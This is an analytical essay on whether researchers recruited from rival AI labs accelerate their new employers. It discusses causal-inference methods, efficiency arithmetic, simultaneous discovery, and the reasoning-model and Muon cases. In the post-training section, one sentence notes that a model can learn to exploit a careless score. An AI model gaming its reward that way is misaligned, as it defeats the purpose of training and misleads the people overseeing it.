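# Measuring whether hired researchers accelerate their new AI employers

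## Why AI companies hire from rivals, and who has moved since 2023

Since 2023, frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the best current level of ability, have hired many of their researchers from one another. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Meta, which owns Facebook. In 2025 Meta offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

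Many people in the industry assume that such a recruit brings know-how that speeds up the new employer. Know-how here means whatever a researcher knows about making models work, whether or not it is written down or secret. The assumption is plausible, but the public evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Knowing how a lab builds a model helps clarify what better evidence would look like.

### How a lab makes a frontier model

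A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model performs well. The main inputs to training are computing power (often just "compute"), data and algorithms. Staff first gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to use. Pre-training comes next. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips run the material through the model, and at each step the program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next fragment of text.

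A pre-trained model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. In post-training, staff train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Engineers also work on making the finished model fast and cheap to use, and on improving its answers by letting it reason for longer.

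Know-how matters at all of these steps. A full pre-training run costs too much to repeat, so researchers try ideas on small models and have to judge which gains will hold at full size. Post-training is much cheaper, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that a good technique there can produce a large jump in ability without a new pre-training run. The hard part is choosing tasks and scores well, since a model can learn to exploit a careless score.

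Much of a lab's effort therefore goes into finding out what to do. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million in compute, excluding all earlier research and trial runs. Outside analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two figures measure different things, so the gap is only a hint, but it suggests that recruits could help most by sharing the results of experiments their new employer would otherwise have to run.

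Past gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much ability a lab gets from a given amount of training computation, also give a rough measure of how much a better method helps. According to research that the RAND study draws on, the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold gain each year. At that rate, a single method that halves the compute needed is equivalent to about eight months of the field's ordinary progress.

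### What a recruit may bring

A researcher hired from a rival most obviously brings general skills, such as writing fast code for thousands of chips, designing clean experiments and reading results sceptically. The new employer would benefit from these skills even if the researcher had forgotten every detail of the old job. A gifted hire from a university would bring some of them too.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly pass on by working together. An engineer who has looked after several huge training runs may be able to tell which disturbances will pass and which call for a restart, without being able to state the rule. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments among the things top researchers offer beyond papers and code.

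There are also algorithmic secrets, unpublished methods that let a lab train a better model, or the same model more cheaply. Some can be explained in a few sentences, while others are training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for a departing researcher to remember. Short secrets can still be important. Participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea as consequential as the transformer, the 2017 network design on which current language models build, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

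The secrets a researcher carries include knowledge of what failed. A researcher who remembers that the old lab spent three months on an idea and then dropped it can save the new lab those three months, though this won't be visible in any product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some secrets give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon the field moves on or someone else has the same idea.

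Finally, a well-known recruit draws other recruits. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed soon after (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). A lab that gains recruits this way may improve because it has more good people, whether or not any of them brought secrets from their former employer.

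An outsider sees only the combined effect of these contributions, which probably work at different speeds. A secret could help within weeks, whereas tacit knowledge has to spread through a new team first. All of them depend on what the new employer already has. The RAND study notes that stolen methods are of little use to anyone without the compute, data and engineers to apply them, and the same is true of what recruits bring.

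### The main moves since 2023

OpenAI drew the first wave from Google. It hired at least five Google AI employees in the months before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and at least four more researchers from Google Brain, then the company's main AI group, in early 2023, as The Information's *OpenAI's Hidden Weapon* (2023) reported. Business Insider's *OpenAI hired Google employees to do 'instrumental' work on ChatGPT* (2023), a summary of that story from February 14, gives a total of more than a dozen. (The word "instrumental" goes back to one unnamed source.)

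In June 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (2025) named the first reported hires as Trapit Bansal, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. Two days later, Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in Bloomberg that Meta had also hired Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Meta made Zhao the group's chief scientist in July, according to Wagner's *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had found candidates partly by going through research papers and listing the most-cited authors, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. Some of what these candidates knew was therefore already published and available to other labs.

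In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, noted that the three would report to the head of applications rather than the head of research. Zoph went on to run sales to businesses. So even a prominent researcher who changes labs may have little to do with training the next model.

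In June 2026, Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known people within about two days. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left for Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*).

Many more researchers change employers than the famous few. The data firm Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan reported from the firm's analysis that, of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about two such people for each one it lost. A lab's progress after a prominent hire therefore also reflects many other arrivals and departures.

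Some people have also moved more than once. Zoph spent six years at Google Brain before he first joined OpenAI (The Next Web, *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*). He then went to Thinking Machines and back to OpenAI. In August 2026 he joined Google DeepMind as a vice president of research, as Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026) confirmed. If recruits carry know-how with them, every large lab must already have much of its rivals' know-how after more than three years of such moves, and the next recruit may add less than the first did.

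Researchers move for money, but also for access to computing power and influence over what a lab builds, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. They also weigh which company is likely to lead the field. This last motive complicates any measurement of their effect on a new employer, because it sends people toward labs that are already doing well. In 2025 engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, according to a study by the investment firm SignalFire reported in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. By then, Anthropic's newest models were ahead of OpenAI's on important coding tests.

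### Why the size of the effect matters

Huge pay packages could be worthwhile even if hires speed up a lab too little for outsiders to notice, so the pay isn't proof of a large acceleration. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* defends the salaries as a small addition to the tens of billions of dollars that these companies plan to spend on data centers. If a company spends $20 billion, a $300 million package is 1.5% of that, so a recruit who made the hardware 1.5% more productive would roughly cover the cost. If efficiency triples each year, it rises by 1.5% in about five days.

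Companies may also hire for reasons other than know-how. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI saw a chance to hamper Thinking Machines' fundraising by hiring its founders. Share prices are not a reliable guide to a researcher's value either. Kahn reported that Google's stock fell more than 5% on the news about Shazeer and Jumper, but Fortune was also reporting a worldwide market fall at the time.

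A lab can keep model weights on guarded servers and limit who reads its code, but it has no such control over what its staff remember. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for their RAND study thought that even the weakest class of adversary, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, could feasibly exploit former employees as a source. The study does not estimate how much any particular leak is worth. Securing weights and code protects most of a lab's lead if recruits speed up a rival by only days, but if they speed it up by many months, the rival can gain much of that lead by hiring, even when security is good.

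AI companies already act as if researchers considerably speed up the rivals that hire them. Nolan wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind had reportedly held some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months on full salary, and that OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and much larger equity grants. DeepMind also introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Delays of this length make sense only if the know-how loses much of its value within a year.

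The law firm Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) describes a series of recent disputes over departing AI employees, in which the allegations often concern copied material. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the criminal case of a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they do not stop tacit expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs.

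Governments are also considering how far to guard know-how. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) listed insider threats among the ways Chinese companies might obtain American algorithmic secrets, but warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft. Strong protection would be expensive because the RAND study's highest security levels involve isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Whether it is worth the expense depends partly on whether the hires described above made their new employers' models better sooner, and by how much.

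## What it means to say a hire sped up a lab

A hire accelerates a lab if the lab reaches a given level of ability earlier than it would have without the hire. As a formula,

acceleration = T₀ − T₁,

where T₁ is the date on which the lab reached the level and T₀ is the date on which the same lab would have reached it had it not made the hire. If a lab reaches the level in March and would otherwise have reached it in May, the acceleration is two months. It can also be negative, for instance when a newcomer's project takes chips away from a better one.

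How much a hire sped up a lab depends on how ability is measured. An expert in training models to write code might help the lab reach a given score on a coding test months sooner, but hardly change when it reaches a given average over many tests. The speedup also depends on the counterfactual, which is what the lab would have done without the hire. Holland (1986) pointed out in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. A lab that fails to recruit a particular researcher usually hires the next person on its list or spends the money on chips, so even a brilliant recruit adds little acceleration if the runner-up was nearly as good.

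The larger difficulty is that nobody observes T₀. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". One of his examples is a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. A test at the end of the year can measure how well the child did, but no test can measure how the same child would have done after the ordinary course. Likewise, nobody can observe how Meta would have done if it had not recruited Shengjia Zhao and his colleagues from OpenAI.

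### Estimating the date nobody observes

One way around the problem is to assume that the lab would have kept progressing at its earlier rate, and to extend that rate past the date of the hire to estimate when the lab would have reached the level anyway. This is risky because the pace of the whole field can change for other reasons. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, the best score on the group's index of model ability began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If a lab kept pace with the field and made a prominent hire that spring, the hire would appear to have nearly doubled the lab's speed.

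Difference-in-differences accounts for such changes by taking the change in an affected group and subtracting the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose a lab's models gained 6 points on some scale in the half-year before a hire and 10 points in the half-year after, while the models of a similar lab that hired nobody gained 6 points and then 9. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the hire appears to add 4 points. But the other lab's gain also rose by 3 points, so only 1 point can be attributed to the hire.

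The subtraction gives the right answer only if the two labs would have followed parallel trends without the hire. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022), a review of the method, explains that one group can be better from the start, as long as the difference between them would have stayed the same. Even this condition is hard for AI labs to meet, because researchers tend to prefer labs that are already improving. The hire must also have no effect before it happens. If a lab delays a big training run until its new chief scientist arrives, its progress looks slower than it should before the arrival and faster afterward.

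The hire must also not affect the comparison lab's progress. This rules out the most tempting comparison, the lab the researcher came from. If a move adds 1 point to the new employer's progress and takes 1 point from the old employer's, subtracting the old employer's change from the new employer's gives 2 points, twice the true effect on the new employer.

An event study applies the same idea period by period. The analyst estimates the difference between affected and unaffected groups for each month or year before and after a dated event, and plots the results. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, notes that the estimates from before the event work as a kind of placebo test. The hire can't have caused anything yet, so these estimates should be close to zero, and a rise in them suggests that something else was already under way. But Roth and colleagues warn that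 this test often fails to detect real differences in trend.

*How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) applies these methods to a large dataset, covering 140 evolutionary biology departments in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008. Of these, 106 hired a star, defined as a scientist in the top tenth by citation-weighted publications. After the star arrived, the department's output per scientist rose by about 46%, excluding the star's own work. The event study found no rise in the years before the hire. A new building or a large donation might explain both the hire and the improvement, so the researchers also looked at developmental biologists at the same universities, who would probably have benefited too. Their output showed no clear increase. The researchers are still cautious about concluding that the hires caused the rise, since stars may choose departments that are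 about to improve.

There are not 140 frontier labs to compare, and the usual margins of error for difference-in-differences assume many affected and many unaffected groups. Roth and colleagues note that they can perform poorly when few groups are affected. There are alternatives for small samples, but they require assumptions of their own. These methods also estimate an average over many hires, so even a very good estimate would not show whether a particular researcher sped up a particular lab.

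### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say a hire sped up a lab may mean that the recruit helped, that the recruit brought secrets, that the lab gained on its rivals, or that the whole field moved faster. Any of these can be true without the others.

A recruit can help a lab a great deal without bringing any secrets. In the biology departments, most of the gain came from the people who joined after the star. The average quality of these later recruits, measured by their earlier publications, rose by about 64%. The scientists already there showed no net gain, though those who worked on topics close to the star's became more productive and the rest may have become less so. *Star-Arrival Effects on Scientists’ Productivity* (McHale, Galetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on existing colleagues as often positive, so the absence of a net gain may not be general.

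A recruit may also pass on a real secret without speeding up the new employer, which may already know it or lack the chips to use it. The recruit may also do worse in the new job. Agrawal and colleagues cite research by Groysberg and others, which found that star financial analysts performed significantly worse after changing firms. Their performance dropped less if they moved with former teammates or joined a firm with better capabilities. If AI research is similar, hiring part of a team may work better than hiring its best-known member alone.

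A lab can gain on a rival without speeding up, so a narrower gap between them doesn't on its own show that a hire accelerated the lab. Suppose a researcher's old employer usually reaches each level of ability six months before the new employer, and the gap falls to four months after the researcher moves. The new employer may have sped up by two months, or it may have carried on as before while the old one slowed down by two months because it lost someone who kept an important project going.

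There is some evidence that departures do harm. Agrawal and colleagues found that when a star left a biology department, the department's output fell and so did the quality of the people it recruited afterwards. They also cite two studies by Waldinger of scientists dismissed from universities in Nazi Germany. The colleagues left behind did not become less productive, but their departments' output fell considerably because the departments had trouble recruiting other successful scientists. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that star hiring looks closer to dividing a pie than to enlarging it. For a company racing a rival, slowing the rival may be worth as much as speeding up, but the two have very different effects on how fast AI as a whole advances.

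Hiring could also speed up every lab. If researchers carry a good method from lab to lab until every lab uses it, they all reach the next level sooner and none gains on the others. Difference-in-differences would miss this benefit because it subtracts whatever the comparison labs gained. An estimate of zero would then mean only that the labs that hired gained no more than the labs that didn't.

### Converting a better method into months

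When a recruit brings a specific method, its value can be converted into time. In a hypothetical example, a researcher joins a lab on January 1 with a method that makes training 1.3 times as efficient, so the lab needs only about 77% as much computation to reach the same level of ability. Without the recruit, the lab's algorithms would have improved sixfold a year, which is the central estimate for the field in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

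After t months of ordinary progress, the lab's efficiency is 6^(t/12) times what it was at the start. Setting this equal to 1.3 and solving for t gives

t = 12 × ln(1.3) / ln(6) ≈ 1.8 months.

The recruit has handed the lab 1.8 months' worth of algorithmic progress.

A gain of 1.3 times is a realistic size for a single method. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he wrote as chief executive of Anthropic in January 2025, said that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of this kind. They are often around 1.2 times, sometimes around 2 times and once in a while around 10 times. He guessed that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. The older research that the RAND study drew on implies roughly threefold. The same method is worth more months when ordinary progress is slower:

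| Gain from the method | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Fourfold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.0 months | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 1.3 times | 2.9 months | 2.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 6.0 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 25.2 months | 19.9 months | 15.4 months |

These figures are less certain than their decimals imply. The estimates that Ho and colleagues obtained from different families of models ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold improvement a year. At fiftyfold, a gain of 1.3 times equals only about 0.8 months of progress. As the rate approaches no improvement, the number of months grows without limit, because a lab whose algorithms never improve would never catch up with the method.

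The formula also holds computing power fixed. Labs keep adding chips, so a lab without the recruit would have reached the next level sooner than the formula implies. On the ability scale that Ho and colleagues constructed, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, while better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. At 0.55 points a year, the lab would make up the difference in about one month instead of 1.8. One month is the better estimate of acceleration for a lab whose compute is growing as fast as the field's. The rest of the example keeps compute fixed for simplicity.

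The gain also has an end date. It stops when the lab would have found the method itself, through its own experiments or from someone else's paper. Suppose the lab would have found it on July 1. If it reaches a new level of ability in April, it does so 1.8 months early. If it reaches one on June 10, it is only three weeks early, because on July 1 it would have had the method anyway and reached the level then. For anything it achieves after July 1 the acceleration is zero. At any moment the acceleration is therefore 1.8 months or the time left until independent discovery, whichever is shorter. (Courts in trade-secret cases consider a similar "head start" when they set damages.)

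A small improvement that a lab would not have found for another year can help it more than a large one it was about to find. If the lab's next big training run starts in March, a method that doubles efficiency adds nothing to that run if the lab's own staff would have found it in February. A method that raises efficiency by a factor of 1.3, but that they would not have found until the following January, improves the March run and every later run that year. Outsiders estimating a recruit's value usually consider how big the idea was, and rarely know how close the new employer already was to having it.

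Strictly speaking, the benefit of a recruit's method lasts a little past the date when the lab would have found it independently. The researchers who would have spent those months looking for it can work on something else, and whatever they find is partly due to the recruit. Even the lab would find it hard to say how much this adds.

### The ideal experiment

The cleanest way to measure acceleration would be to randomize which hires go ahead. Several labs would list the researchers they wanted who were willing to come, and a lottery would determine which of them could move. A milder version would let everyone move but delay a randomly chosen half by six months. Because the two groups would be assigned at random, they would not differ systematically in their labs' momentum or budgets.

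No lab is likely to agree to such an experiment, and there are too few labs for it to work. Suppose the date on which a lab reaches a given level has a standard deviation of about three months, for reasons unrelated to the hire. By the usual sample-size formula, the experiment would then need about 45 labs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.8 months. With only a handful of labs, a real acceleration of that size would most likely go undetected, even if every lab cooperated.

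In other industries, chance has sometimes decided which companies get to hire. The US government allocates some H-1B visas, which let companies employ skilled foreign workers, by lottery. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, compared companies that won these lotteries with companies that lost. An additional visa had at most a modest effect on innovation, too small to distinguish statistically from zero, and it displaced about 1.5 other workers at the firm. Companies that hire on these visas grow faster and innovate more than others, but Doran and colleagues attribute this to other differences between the firms. Most H-1B workers are not star AI researchers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI labs. But there too, companies that hire many sought-after people would probably look successful even if those people made no difference.

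Rules that limit an employer's control over when it hires can also help. In a draft paper on scholars whom a tax break drew back to Italy, Creanza relied on public universities there having limited freedom to choose when they hired. That makes it less likely that they hired just as they were about to improve anyway. Creanza found that the groups the scholars joined became substantially more productive.

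Google DeepMind's reported noncompete clauses delay some moves, but they probably don't offer anything similar for AI. The company presumably imposes the longest delays on the people whose know-how it values most, so recruits who start late are not comparable with those who start early.

### What a lab could learn from its own records

Without an experiment, the best evidence would come from the new employer's internal records, such as messages, design documents, experiment logs and dated code changes. An investigator could use these to list the methods that went into a model, find out who proposed each one, and check whether anyone at the lab was already working on it before the recruit arrived. The recruit probably brought a method forward by weeks if another team had planned the same experiment for the following month, but could have brought it forward by a year or more if the lab had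 tried the idea and given up.

The investigator could then estimate each method's contribution with an ablation, which means retraining the model without the method and measuring how much more computation it needs to reach the same performance. The investigator would use the formula above to convert the result into months, and the evidence on independent discovery to set the end date. This procedure can go wrong in several ways.

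Labs' largest training runs are too expensive to repeat, so they do most ablations on small models, but a method's value can change with model size. A recent example is Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule a training program uses to adjust a model's weights. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared Muon with AdamW, the standard choice. Muon was about 1.3 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At sixfold growth, that makes Muon worth 1.8 months at the smaller size and less than three weeks at the larger. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which tested models of up to 4 billion weights, reports that Muon needs 10 to 15% less training text than AdamW for the same result. This works out at 1.1 to 1.2 times, close to the figure for 1.2 billion weights.

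The error can also be an underestimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it displaced in language models. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one, so an ablation on small models would have badly undervalued the transformer.

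The result also depends on how carefully the lab tunes the model it trains without the method. Many researchers have claimed that their new optimizer doubles the speed of training. Wen and colleagues found that many of these claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW, and that adjusting a single setting in one widely used recipe could double training speed. A recruit who champions a method has a reason to tune it well and may tune the alternative less carefully, so someone else should run the comparison.

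A lab also cannot estimate the months saved by each method separately and add them up. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain was 7.9 times, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. At sixfold growth per year, these come to about 14 and 21 months, so a lab that credited each method to a different recruit would overstate their combined contribution by about seven months.

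Records can also mislead about who saved the lab time. A recruit who hears five proposals at a meeting and says which one worked at the old lab may save more time than anyone who made a proposal, but the documents will credit a colleague with the idea. Staff may also avoid writing down that something came from a former employer, because that could help the employer in court. An investigator would have to interview people as well as read their messages, and the interviews would rely on memory.

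Outsiders have seen some internal evidence of this general kind. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a report that relied on non-public material, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR, an independent evaluator, also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review concerned the risk from AI systems that do AI research, but a similar arrangement could work for a study of hires.

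Even a perfect set of ablations would miss much of what recruits contribute. An ablation can only remove something that is in the model, so it cannot measure the value of better judgement or of avoiding dead ends. Experiment logs might contain some evidence of these benefits, for example if the lab began to abandon bad ideas sooner after the recruit arrived, but they would not be enough to quantify them reliably.

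An ablation also leaves out the contribution of people who join because the recruit did. In the biology departments, these later hires were the main source of the improvement. If the same holds for AI labs, a careful study of imported methods could find an acceleration of a few weeks and still miss most of the effect.

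## Rival explanations such as simultaneous discovery and public papers

Outsiders rarely see a lab's internal records, so they usually know only that it hired someone from a rival and later released a better model, perhaps with a method the rival had used first. The new employer might have found that method itself or read about it in a paper, and the model might be better mainly because the lab bought more chips. If overlooked, most of these explanations make a hire look more valuable than it was, though a few make it look less valuable.

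### Simultaneous discovery

Simultaneous discovery means that two groups reach the same idea independently at about the same time. A recruit's method helps only until the lab would have found it anyway, so a measurement that ignores this possibility overstates the acceleration.

Sociologists have collected examples of simultaneous discovery for more than a century. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 and asked whether inventions were inevitable. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* recounts that critics attacked the list for being imprecise about how similar two discoveries had to be to count as the same one.

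Robert Merton, another sociologist, returned to simultaneous discovery in 1961 with 264 cases. He called a discovery made once a "singleton" and one made several times a "multiple", and argued that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). A discovery may look like a singleton only because everyone else stopped looking once they heard about it. Merton still thought individuals mattered, and considered a scientific genius equivalent to many lesser scientists because it would take that many to make the same discoveries. On this view, a star recruit could speed up a lab considerably even if others would eventually have had all the recruit's ideas.

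Merton was also careful about the word "inevitable". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. So they can't say how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely by a given date, which we would need to know to estimate acceleration.

Michaël Bikard, a management scholar, automated the search for what he calls "idea twins". His program looks for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite side by side, which suggests that the field credits both teams with the same discovery. It found 10,927 pairs. For each pair, he also measured how often other papers cite the two together, how similar their texts are, how many months separate them and whether a journal published them back to back. Other researchers can use these measures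 to set their own standard for what counts as a twin. Bikard hopes the method will revive research on simultaneous discovery, which the criticism of the 1922 list may have discouraged.

None of these collections shows how common simultaneous discovery is, because none started from a full list of discoveries. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that come closer. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63% had been beaten to a result at least once, and 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of protein structures found a similar risk, 2.9%. Its evidence that teams worked independently is unusually good, because they deposit their results confidentially in a shared database before they publish.

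Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. But important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody else publishes an idea within 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in the most important ideas but little in the details.

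Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that the overwhelming majority of inventions are developed independently by two or more teams at roughly the same time. He relies heavily on historical lists and famous inventions, so his conclusion probably holds better for big ideas than for ordinary ones. He also cites evidence that 90–98% of modern patent lawsuits target independent inventors rather than copiers. Patents can cover products that are not much alike, but the figure is still a reason not to infer copying from resemblance.

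Citation studies have trouble showing that discoveries were made independently. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) treated influential papers as multiple discoveries if they displaced the same earlier work, and found that a few earlier works had far more such successors than chance would predict. But two papers can displace the same work without making the same discovery, and one team may have known about the other.

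Simultaneous discovery may be more common in AI than it looks. Huang (2026) notes in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* that AI researchers post papers online so quickly that ideas spread within months. A team that has nearly finished the same work as another team may read and cite the other team's paper before publishing, which makes its own discovery look like a follow-up. Published papers also leave out whatever labs keep secret.

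Secrecy should also make real simultaneous discovery less common. During the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, scientists on the two sides moved toward different topics, according to research that Clancy describes. If frontier labs publish less and their methods similarly diverge, a sudden match between two labs' methods will be better evidence that someone brought the method from one lab to the other.

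To distinguish simultaneous discovery from a hire's effect, outsiders without access to the new employer's records can check whether labs that made no relevant hire developed the same method at about the same time.

### Reasoning models, September 2024 to January 2025

Reasoning models allow such a check. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, on September 12, 2024. Its post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length. It also reported that the model's accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think. OpenAI included a few full examples of the model's reasoning but did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the scoring, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

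On January 20, 2025, 130 days later, two Chinese labs released reasoning models trained with very similar methods. DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, and Moonshot AI published *Kimi k1.5*. Both labs gave their models problems with answers that a program could check, and rewarded correct final answers rather than individual steps. To decide how much to reinforce an answer, both compared its score with the scores of the model's other attempts at the same problem, so they did not need the usual second model to predict how well an attempt would go. Neither used tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations. DeepSeek tried it and reported that it had failed.

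DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to raise an earlier model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Part of the method was public before o1. DeepSeek had described its way of comparing attempts in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's own researchers had published *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May 2023, but it recommended scoring each step of a solution, which neither Chinese lab ended up doing. In November 2024 DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model, and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI published *Tulu 3*, which included a recipe for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A capable lab could therefore have assembled most of the method from public sources by the end of 2024, and after January 20, 2025, it could have followed DeepSeek's paper.

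DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have developed their recipes independently of each other, but both followed OpenAI's o1 announcement, which showed every lab that this kind of training was worth a large investment. That was among the most valuable things a recruit could have told them a month earlier. There was also a technical reason for several labs to succeed at once. Lemley notes that inventors often reach the same invention at about the same time when some constraint suddenly loosens, as when batteries become much cheaper. Reinforcement learning on hard problems works only if a model sometimes gets them right, since otherwise there is nothing to reward, and by 2024 several labs had models good enough for that.

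Neither Chinese lab is publicly known to have hired anyone who worked on o1. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and a leading expert on reinforcement learning, joined Anthropic in August 2024, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Anthropic could probably have built a reasoning model without him, since two labs without such a hire had released theirs a month earlier. The two dates therefore don't establish that Schulman brought the method with him. He may still have made the model better or helped finish it sooner, but the dates don't show whether he did.

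### Muon, a method that spread through publication

A public paper can produce the same misleading sequence, since a lab may adopt a published method shortly after hiring someone who knows it. A simple before-and-after comparison would then attribute the paper's effect to the hire. The history of Muon, the optimizer from the previous section, shows how easily this could happen.

Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, introduced Muon in October 2024 as part of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The code was public. For each table of weights, Muon evens out the change that an ordinary optimizer would make, so that a few dominant directions do not outweigh the rest. In December, Jordan and several collaborators explained the method in a post on his website, where they credited related earlier work, including a similar optimizer that Tuddenham and colleagues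 proposed in 2022.

It remained unclear whether Muon would work for large models. In February 2025 Moonshot reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that it did, after two modifications. One kept the weights from growing too large, and the other adjusted the size of the changes to the weights for tables of different shapes. Moonshot used the modified version to train a model with 16 billion weights, and estimated that Muon needed about 52% as much computation as AdamW, the standard optimizer. In July it released Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights and was trained with a version of Muon modified further to keep training stable. Moonshot cited Jordan's post, so there is little doubt about how it learned of the method.

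Jordan did change jobs, but he went to OpenAI. His co-author Yuchen Jin remarked in June 2025 that the post had got him in.

Had Jordan joined Moonshot instead, the case for a hire's effect would have looked overwhelming. Within months of his post, his new employer would have been using his own invention at large scale and reporting that it nearly doubled training efficiency. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, doubling it is worth 4.6 months of ordinary progress, and an observer might have credited Jordan with all of them. In reality Moonshot got the method without hiring him. (The gain was probably smaller too, given the lower figures that Wen and colleagues measured.)

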